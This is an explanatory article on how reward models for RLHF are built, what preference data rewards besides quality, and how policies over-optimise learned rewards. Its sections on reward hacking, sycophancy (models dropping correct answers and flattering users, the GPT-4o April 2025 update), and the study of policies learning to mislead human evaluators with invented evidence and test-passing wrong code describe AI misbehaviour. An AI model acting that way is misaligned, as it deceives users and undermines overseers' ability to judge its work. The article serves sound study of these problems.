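# Reward models for training language models from human feedback: how they are built, how they are exploited, and how to make them more transparent and harder to game

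## How do people's choices become a reward?

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how good people would find the answer. Developers use it mainly to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. It can then continue almost any document, but this training does not favour answers that help the person asking. Developers therefore add further training, in which the model writes answers, the answers are scored, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This requires far more answers than people could score, so a reward model scores them instead, after learning from a much smaller number of human judgments. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback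 (RLHF) and refer to the language model being trained as the policy.

Training does not need people's choices when a formula can define the reward. A chess program, for example, can earn a point for each win. Nobody has such a formula for a good letter of condolence, and even simpler tasks are hard to specify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot learning to scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and a simple function that roughly captures the task will often produce behaviour that scores well but is not what people wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. The system raises the proxy reward, which is the score that training maximises, in ways that do not serve the goal the score stands for.

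Summarisation did have a formula, ROUGE, which scores a summary by its overlap with one that a person wrote. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) compared pairs of summaries and checked how often the one with the higher ROUGE score was also the one their human labellers preferred. This happened about 57% of the time for summaries from ordinary fine-tuned models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, for the better summaries from a model trained on human feedback.

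People can often recognise a good answer without being able to define or write one. Asking them which of two answers is better avoids the need for marks out of ten, which different people use differently and which may drift over an afternoon even when one person gives them all. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give than absolute scores in some of their tasks, and just as useful for learning what people preferred.

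### From a choice to a score

Most later accounts start from the recipe for InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built at OpenAI from the language model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, which were answers that hired labellers had written to some of about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model later serves as the reference policy, the model before any training against a reward. They then sampled between four and nine answers to each of a further set of prompts and had a labeller rank them. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. These records of which answer somebody preferred are the preference data.

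The reward model is a converted language model. A language model's last layer turns its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model draws the next token using these scores. Developers replace that layer with one that has a single output. In *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert describes the usual arrangement, in which the new layer takes as input the internal state at the last token, after the network has processed the whole prompt and answer. The new layer starts from random values, but the rest of the network keeps what it learned from text, which is why tens of thousands of comparisons can be enough to train the reward model.

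What remains is to fit the number to the choices. No labeller ever supplied a number, so developers need an assumption that links scores to choices, and nearly all of them take the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It holds that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. For answers A and B with scores r(A) and r(B),

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

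where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Chess ratings work the same way: a gap in Elo points between two players gives the odds of one beating the other.

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 1.0. The gap is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is 0.73, so the model predicts that a person will choose A 73% of the time. Fitting then penalises the model according to how little probability it gave to the choice the labeller really made:

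loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the labeller chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller chose B, which the model had given a probability of only 27%, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over all recorded pairs, which raises the scores of chosen answers and lowers those of rejected ones. When the chosen answer scores 3.0 higher than the rejected one, the loss is below 0.05, so there is little left to correct.

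When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data because each answer appeared in several pairs. They got much better accuracy by processing all the pairs from one prompt at once. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance of a "wrong" choice shrinks towards zero as the gap between the two rewards grows, but real people occasionally press the wrong button however obvious the answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore built in a 10% chance that the person had answered at random.

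Because the assumption gives each answer a single score, it also loses the difference between disagreement and indecision. A predicted 73% preference for A may mean that about three in four people firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, or that everyone is wavering.

A score is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt. Adding the same constant c to both scores in the formula multiplies every exponential by exp(c), which cancels, so scores of 102.0 and 101.0 give the same 73% probability and the same loss as 2.0 and 1.0. Labellers never compare answers to different prompts, so each prompt can have a different constant without changing how well the scores fit the preference data. A score of 2.0 on a question about tax and a score of −1.0 on a request for a poem therefore do not show that the tax answer is better. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so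 that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero, but this moved all scores by the same amount and left the offsets between prompts unchanged.

### Training the policy against the score

With the reward model fixed, the policy writes an answer to a prompt and the reward model scores the finished text. A reinforcement learning algorithm then raises the probability of answers that did better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. Reinforcement learning is necessary because an answer is a series of discrete choices, and the score can't be differentiated back through them. Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues both used PPO (proximal policy optimisation). Many developers now use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each one's score with the group's average. Subtracting the average also removes the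 arbitrary constant in the reward model's scores.

Left alone, this would push the policy towards whatever text gets the highest score, including text unlike anything the labellers ever saw, where the reward model is guessing. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the reference policy. The measure of distance is the KL divergence, the average of ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] over answers y that the policy writes, where π(y) is the probability that the policy gives to an answer and π₀(y) the probability under the reference policy. Training maximises

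average reward − β × KL divergence,

with β setting the price of distance. Stiennon and colleagues give the penalty a second purpose as well: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer.

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out along with its consequences. For each prompt, the best policy is

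π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, take the reference policy's probability for each answer, multiply by the exponential of reward over β, and rescale. Here is a prompt with only three possible answers:

| Answer | Score | Reference policy | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 60% | 28% | 7% |
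| B | 1.0 | 30% | 38% | 27% |
| C | 2.0 | 10% | 34% | 66% |

For β = 1, the multiplied weights are 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing each by their sum, 2.15, gives the fourth column. The average score rises from 0.50 under the reference policy to 1.06, with a KL divergence of 0.30, so the objective is 0.77. Always writing C would earn a score of 2.0, but the KL divergence would be 2.30 and the objective −0.30, which is worse than not training. Halving β reduces the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and C's probability rises to two thirds.

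Adding a constant to all three scores multiplies all three weights by the same factor and leaves their probabilities unchanged, so it does no harm here that the scores are only determined up to a constant. But if the reward model overrates C by one point, C's odds against each of the other answers rise by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and 7.4 at β = 0.5. Errors like this lead to overoptimisation, the stage of training at which the score keeps rising while quality as people judge it falls.

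A reward model can also improve answers without any change to the policy's weights. In best-of-N, the policy writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model keeps the one with the highest score. With the reference policy above and N = 4, the chance that C appears at least once, and so is chosen, is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Training at β = 1 gave C the same probability, but the probabilities of the other two answers differ. A is chosen only if all four samples are A, which happens 13% of the time. Each delivered answer requires the computation of generating four. Researchers like best-of-N because it needs no training run, and Stiennon and colleagues used it to compare ROUGE with their reward models. As N grew, picking summaries by ROUGE stopped improving them sooner than picking by the reward models did, and at a much lower level of quality. Developers also use reward models to select data for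 ordinary fine-tuning, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution above to express the reward in terms of the best policy, as r(y) = β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z. Z is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute for real text. But Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference of scores, so it cancels. This leaves the same loss as before, with β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] in place of the score. Developers can minimise it by adjusting the policy directly on the recorded pairs, with no scoring network and no sampling during training. Suppose β is 0.1, and the policy has become twice as likely as the reference policy to write the chosen answer and half as likely to write the rejected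 one. The implied rewards then differ by 0.14, which gives the labeller's choice a predicted probability of 53%, and training continues to widen the gap. In tests on models of up to six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), DPO did as well as PPO-based RLHF or better. However, Zhong and colleagues note that the implicit rewards in such policies are generally less accurate for judging answers than reward models built for the purpose.

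### How much data, and how much agreement

Researchers used the method on simulated robots and Atari games before applying it to language models. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed contractors pairs of video clips one to two seconds long and asked which showed better behaviour. Contractors needed three to five seconds for each pair, and each simulated robotics task used 700 comparisons. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task that had no ready-made reward function. People continued comparing clips while the agent trained, which kept it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

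Language tasks needed far more comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Labellers preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Ouyang and colleagues then went beyond summarization to whatever requests customers typed, with about 40 contractors and 33,000 prompts for the reward model. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. That result did much to make RLHF standard practice.

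The labellers often disagreed, though they agreed more than the 50% expected from random choices. In the summarisation work, labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. For InstructGPT, the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who produced none of the data agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

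Disagreement between labellers limits the measured accuracy of any reward model. If labellers choose independently and agree 72.6% of the time, a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would still match a single labeller on only 73% to 84% of pairs, depending on how the disagreement is spread. The InstructGPT reward models reached 72.4% on labellers whose choices they had trained on and 69.6% on other labellers, fairly close to what the data allow. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, and doubling the size of the reward model added about 1.8. At that rate, gaining five more points from additional comparisons alone would take over twenty times as many.

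A reward model fitted this way reflects the preferences of a particular group rather than human values in general. Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT follows the stated preferences of one such group, mostly their labellers and themselves. Any preference the group has for things other than quality also affects the scores.

### Where learned rewards remain in 2026

For many tasks, a program can check the answer, for example by comparing a sum with the known solution or running code against tests. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) places a newer kind of reward, based on rubrics, between RLVR and RLHF. A rubric is a list of written criteria. A language model judges the answer against them, and its verdicts are combined into one number. Rubrics can be used for tasks that have no exact check,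 but the reward then depends heavily on the quality of the judge.

Developers who release their models' weights publish a good deal about where they use checks and where they use reward models. In their 2026 reports, checks now supply the reward for most training in mathematics, coding and the use of software tools. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), from the chip maker Nvidia, describes training with verifiable rewards as the primary stage of reinforcement learning. Next comes a separate stage for software engineering, and then RLHF to improve instruction-following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. For the coding and search agents in *GLM-5* (2026), the Chinese company Zhipu built more than 10,000 training environments in which a program can verify success.

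Checks and learned judgments are less distinct than their names suggest. A mathematical answer can be written in many equivalent ways, and a rule may miss some of them. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese developer StepFun, uses rules for logic, code and instruction-following but a language model to verify answers in science and mathematics. Over 450 training steps, the model-based verifier gave results 2.0% better on average than a standard rule-based one. GLM-5's reasoning training also takes some of its right-or-wrong verdicts from judge models. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) whose environments include chat and safety alongside mathematics and code. Rules alone seem unlikely to be able to grade a conversation, so some of these "verifiable" rewards probably come from models.

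Learned rewards are still used where no check exists, as in open-ended chat, writing, role-play and tone. In most of these reports, a generative reward model, which writes an assessment before it gives its score or verdict, has replaced the network that outputs a single number. Nvidia trained one on human preference data for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), citing earlier studies in which such models generalised better than Bradley–Terry ones and so lowered the risk of reward hacking. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a reward model of the same design to compare every pair among the answers that the policy samples for a prompt. This takes a lot of compute, since 16 answers would mean 120 comparisons, each with its own written reasoning. StepFun's version compares each answer with one fixed reference answer and returns the likelihood that the answer wins. StepFun trains it on preference pairs with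 a logistic loss much like the Bradley–Terry loss above.

Zhipu still mixes all the types. It describes rules as precise and readable but narrow. It considers outcome reward models, trained networks that score the finished answer, steady and efficient but easier for the policy to exploit through superficial patterns, and generative ones harder to exploit but noisier. DeepSeek has moved furthest from the 2022 recipe. For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces scalar reward models with the policy itself, which acts as a generative reward model guided by rubrics and is trained to judge while it is trained to answer. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small and varied set of human annotations, whereas InstructGPT needed rankings for 33,000 prompts. But because the same model writes and grades the answers, its grading may well have the same blind spots as its writing.

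## What do people's choices reward besides quality?

A reward model can go wrong by predicting people's choices badly, for example because it has seen too few comparisons. It can also go wrong by accurately predicting choices that people would take back on reflection, such as a vote for a confident answer that turns out to be false. More data of the same kind helps with bad predictions, but it only makes the reward model copy bad choices more exactly. Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held back from training, which cannot expose bad choices because the test treats whatever people chose as correct. To find bad choices, researchers have to examine the preference data or compare people's choices with an independent measure of quality.

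### Reading a preference dataset

A comparison records which answer won but not why. One way to infer the reasons is to check a list of traits against people's choices. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) does this with a judge, a language model that picks the answer in each pair that shows more of a trait, such as confidence, or declares a tie. It then compares the judge's picks with people's choices. Its strength measure multiplies the share of pairs in which the judge picked one answer by Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Suppose the judge finds a difference in confidence in 60% of pairs, and people chose the more confident answer in 65% of those. Chance agreement would be 50%, so kappa is (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.30, and strength is 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18.

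Findeis and colleagues applied this to 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers. Structured formatting had the highest strength (0.17), followed by verbosity (0.16) and factual correctness (0.11). Confident statements had a strength of 0.10, and admitting limits or uncertainty had a strength of −0.05. Correctness may rank third partly because many pairs of answers don't differ in correctness, which lowers its strength however much voters care about it.

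Expert labellers favour verbosity only slightly less than non-experts do. In the MultiPref dataset, experts, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo all judged the same 10,000 pairs of responses. The strength of the preference for verbosity was 0.30 and 0.32 in the two sets of expert choices, 0.37 in both non-expert sets, and 0.38 for GPT-4-Turbo, so replacing the people with GPT-4-Turbo would have made the preference stronger.

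Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, find features in the data instead of starting from a prepared list, so they can detect preferences that nobody thought to test. They turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each difference with a few active features. It learns 32 features for each dataset, with about four active in any pair. A language model examines five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature. The researchers keep the description only if a second model can use it to recognise the feature in other pairs. Finally, a regression that holds length constant estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen.

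Only the last step uses the votes. The earlier steps show which preferences a dataset can measure. If both answers in every pair express secular values, for example, the votes can't reveal a preference between secular and traditional values. On average, the readable features improved on chance about two thirds as much as a trained reward model did when predicting choices. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness, so their results concern taste and values more than truth.

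Movva and colleagues found contradictory preferences across seven datasets. Reddit users and Chatbot Arena voters favour answers with jokes, but the crowdworkers whose choices make up Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset disfavour them. Those crowdworkers also disfavour answers that go along with violent or illegal requests, but on Chatbot Arena, refusing lowers an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, the largest effect there. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs of answers, they found that voters had often chosen unsafe text over a proper refusal. Developers commonly mix such datasets, which trains the reward model to both reward and penalise the same behaviour.

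A bad preference can sometimes be corrected once it is found. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the Chatbot Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no measurable loss elsewhere. Other features need more care. In Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries, answers that mention environmental sustainability lose 34 points. Most of these annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning, and the examples suggest that they were rejecting sustainability advice that was irrelevant to the prompt. Their choices were reasonable, but a reward model could learn from them to penalise the subject even where it is relevant.

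*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) condenses a dataset of people's choices into a short list of written principles. A language model proposes principles that would explain a sample of the choices, and an algorithm groups similar principles and draws one from each group. A language model then tests these principles against the recorded pairs, and the ones that pass form a "constitution". The constitution is a good summary if a language model can use it to reproduce the original choices.

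But a list of principles does not include a rule for resolving conflicts between them. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, applied the same lists in two ways and averaged the results over three datasets and six model set-ups. A language model reading the list matched people's choices 64.5% of the time, and a majority vote among the principles matched them 60.7% of the time. The two methods agreed with each other on only 73% of pairs, so the decision often depended on the method as well as the list. Rewriting vague principles raised agreement between the methods to 78%.

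### What people say they want

None of these methods involves asking people what they were trying to reward. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 participants stated how important seven qualities were to them, including factuality, safety and helpfulness, and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models on a scale of 1 to 100. Among answers to the same prompt, length had the strongest association with ratings: an increase of one standard deviation was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher. Relevance to the prompt was associated with 3.7 more points, and refusals or disclaimers with 2.1 fewer. Cautious phrases made almost no difference, although participants had rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average.

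Part of this apparent gap between what people say and what they do comes from the measurement. Cautious phrases were only weakly related to how safe participants thought an answer was. When Chen and colleagues replaced such text features with other participants' impressions of each model, people who gave a quality higher priority did give higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on it. Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, so readers seem to infer the qualities they want partly from surface features. Ratings alone can't show whether this is a mistake, because they don't establish whether the longer answers really were more informative.

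### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy, is a clearer case because researchers can often check whether the user was right. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants judged poems, arguments and mathematical solutions more favourably when the user claimed to like them. They often abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

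The developers of all five had used human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in that feedback. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. They then fitted the logistic formula from the Bradley–Terry model to people's choices, replacing the difference between two scores with a weighted sum of these features. The fitted model correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Being truthful also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

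"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also compared answers that endorsed 266 misconceptions with answers that corrected them. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure exaggerates the problem, because each endorsement was the most convincing of 4,096 samples and the bare corrections gave no explanation. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also generally preferred the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder, so collecting more votes like theirs would not have removed the fault.

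Optimising answers against the Claude 2 reward model increased some forms of sycophancy during reinforcement learning and reduced others during best-of-N sampling. The policy was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so human preferences can be only part of the explanation.

Agreement is often the right response, and a labeller who prefers an answer confirming a true claim is not rewarding flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases by using a language model to label the user's claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and to rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The model's labels matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus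 the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | All graded pairs | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset, so the overall preference for agreement is weak. In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, the preference is stronger when the user was right about a fact than when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Chatbot Arena shows the opposite pattern, possibly because its voters judge answers to their own prompts and are therefore the people a good answer would contradict.

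These results weaken the simple explanation that models learn flattery from labellers who like it. But a reward model could learn to favour agreement even from sensible choices. If most claims in a dataset are valid, labellers will tend to choose responses that agree with them, and the reward model may then reward agreement with false claims too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it by training a model on the datasets.

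They did show that AI judges can introduce the same pressure without any human choices. They had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values that seemed likely to favour agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and some of these instructions rewarded validating the user's views. They then trained a small Llama model against each set of instructions and against a version that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average when the judge emphasised the value and in 36.9% when it favoured the opposite. The difference is small, but it was in the same direction for all 20 values, whereas randomly chosen values produced differences in both directions.

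### Answers that people have no time to check

Labellers may also reward a false answer because they cannot spot the error in the time they have. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes such errors harder to spot. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer two-choice questions about long stories and argue for its choice. They trained one version with a reward model fitted to people's judgments of such arguments, and another with a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. A second model wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed the two easiest tests for each problem. The researchers chose this reward because people in a pilot study had checked programs with a few simple tests.

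Wen and colleagues then asked people whether outputs from before and after training were correct. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. The last column counts only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | People's judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
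|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the models were trained, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their outputs, although correctness barely improved. The trained question-answering models invented more persuasive evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. The trained programming models wrote code that was harder to read, and their incorrect programs could still pass every test that the evaluators wrote.

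*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, identifies a serious weakness in the question-answering result, which they found in the code. The reward models never received the story, so they could judge only how an argument sounded. The policy received a story cut so short that in 86–88% of cases it did not contain enough to determine the answer. When Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena setting with full stories, a newer Llama model and written reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they removed the story again and kept the rest of the newer set-up, the policy learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings.

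Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design, since human judges often lack the full picture too. The error rates show how much more often people can be fooled after a policy trains against a scorer that cannot check its claims, but they are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, where the reward model can usually read what the policy read. This criticism applies less to the programming result, though that set-up also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

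### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into the problem in ChatGPT. On 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, and by Sunday 27 April, it could see that the model was behaving badly. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

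OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives a fuller explanation. The update combined several changes, including new uses of memory and fresher data, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI reported no experiment separating the effects of these changes, so it is unknown how much the clicks contributed.

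Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release evaluations measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. Those reactions were not an independent check on the new reward signal, because the A/B test measured clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, which would favour much the same agreeable behaviour.

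In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), OpenAI had blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In the second post, it announced sycophancy tests for its release process and promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. It also planned early trials with volunteers and promised to take its hands-on testers more seriously. OpenAI did not make clear in either post whether it kept using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training.

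### One score for people who disagree

OpenAI also conceded in the first post that a single default could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. A single reward score has the same problem. Suppose answer A makes a joke about an illness and answer B does not. Three quarters of labellers like A slightly better, by 1 point on the reward scale, and the other quarter strongly prefer B, by 5 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone in the majority chooses A 73.1% of the time and someone in the minority 0.7% of the time. When developers pool the choices, A wins

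0.75 × 73.1% + 0.25 × 0.7% = 55.0%

of comparisons. The reward model therefore learns to score A higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20 points, which is nobody's opinion. The average of the labellers' own preferences is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 5 = −0.5, which favours B. (This assumes that one person's points are comparable with another's, which is open to dispute.) The minority's strong feelings hardly count because nobody can choose B more than 100% of the time. Raising their preference from 5 points to 50 would lower A's share by less than 0.2 percentage points.

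Training then enlarges A's small lead. If the reference policy writes A and B equally often, the best policy writes A 55% of the time at β = 1 and 88% of the time at β = 0.1. Real datasets contain minorities like this one, at least on matters of style. In the Community Alignment dataset, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers an answer's win rate by 48 points, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs.

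The main response is to stop fitting one score for everybody. A reward model can instead score each answer separately for each group or person, or predict a spread of scores for each answer. Developers can then tell an answer that divides people from one that everybody finds mediocre. In the example, separate scores would recover the gaps of 1 and 5 points. But scoring by group requires enough choices from each group and a way to tell who belongs to it.

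So far, the measured gains from modeling individual preferences are small. Movva and colleagues learned each annotator's preference between paragraphs and lists from up to 16 conversations, which improved the prediction of that person's other choices by about 1%. In the PRISM dataset, Chen and colleagues found that personal information added at most 0.13 percentage points to prediction accuracy, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of everyone's pooled choices. Participants did differ consistently, especially in how much they valued length, but a median of six conversations each was too few to estimate the differences well. Accuracy may also understate how much these differences matter, because it counts mild and strong preferences equally.

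Personalisation can also bring sycophancy back. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with a description of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points. Movva and colleagues suggest personalising only low-risk features, such as formatting, and not political ones. For features that aren't personalised, a developer with separate scores for each group still has to decide how to combine them, for instance by using the average or by protecting the group that would lose most.

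## What happens when a model is optimised hard against a learned reward?

A reward model overrates some answers and underrates others, even when the choices it learned from were sound. These errors largely cancel out across a random sample of answers, but not among the highest-scoring ones, because being overrated is one way for an answer to get a high score. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning both favour high-scoring answers, so they also favour the answers that the reward model overrates most.

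If the errors are pure noise, the gains are smaller than the scores suggest, but they are still gains. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case in which quality and error are independent and both follow normal distributions. Of the amount by which an answer's score exceeds the average, the share that reflects real quality is, on average,

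variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

Suppose quality and error both have variance 1. The highest-scoring of 100 answers then scores about 3.5 points above the average, but half of that is error, so its quality is only 1.8 points above average. Picking the highest-quality answer would have gained 2.5 points. With 10,000 answers, picking by score gains 2.7 points of quality. Choosing from more answers wastes effort in this case but never lowers quality.

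Quality can fall if the reward model's errors depend on features of the answers, such as length. Gao and colleagues give the example of preference data in which longer answers were always better. The reward model may learn from this that length is good in itself. Training then pushes the policy towards answers longer than any the labellers saw, and the score keeps rising even though the extra length no longer helps. In other experiments with the InstructGPT set-up, Gao and colleagues saw policies write very long answers even where people would have preferred short ones.

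### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Tracking quality throughout training takes far more human judgments than researchers can afford, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model in place of the labellers. This "gold" model was the six-billion-parameter reward model built for InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-N or by PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

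They plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the reference policy. For best-of-N, the divergence follows from N alone. Let u be the fraction of the reference policy's answers that score below the chosen one. For one random answer, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of N, its density is N × u^(N−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density gives

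KL divergence = ln N − (N − 1)/N,

provided that no two answers tie. This comes to 0.6 nats for N = 4, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10.0 for N = 60,000. (Nats are the units of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.)

Different formulas fitted the gold reward for best-of-N and for reinforcement learning. Both start the gold reward at zero and have two fitted constants, α for the early gain and β for the decline. (This β is unrelated to the weight on the distance penalty in the training objective.) The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. At distance d, the slope is α − 2βd for best-of-N and α − β ln d − β for reinforcement learning.

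| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | d(α − βd) | d(α − β ln d) |
| Distance at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which all gains are lost | α/β | exp(α/β) |

For best-of-N, the gains vanish at twice the peak distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, they vanish at 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold reward under best-of-N peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, or about 1,400 samples. At 60,000 samples it is still 1.16, and losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. The gold reward falls this slowly because the divergence in best-of-N grows only with the logarithm of N. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy that the last step produced, and Gao and colleagues found that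 the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a long run can easily go past the peak.

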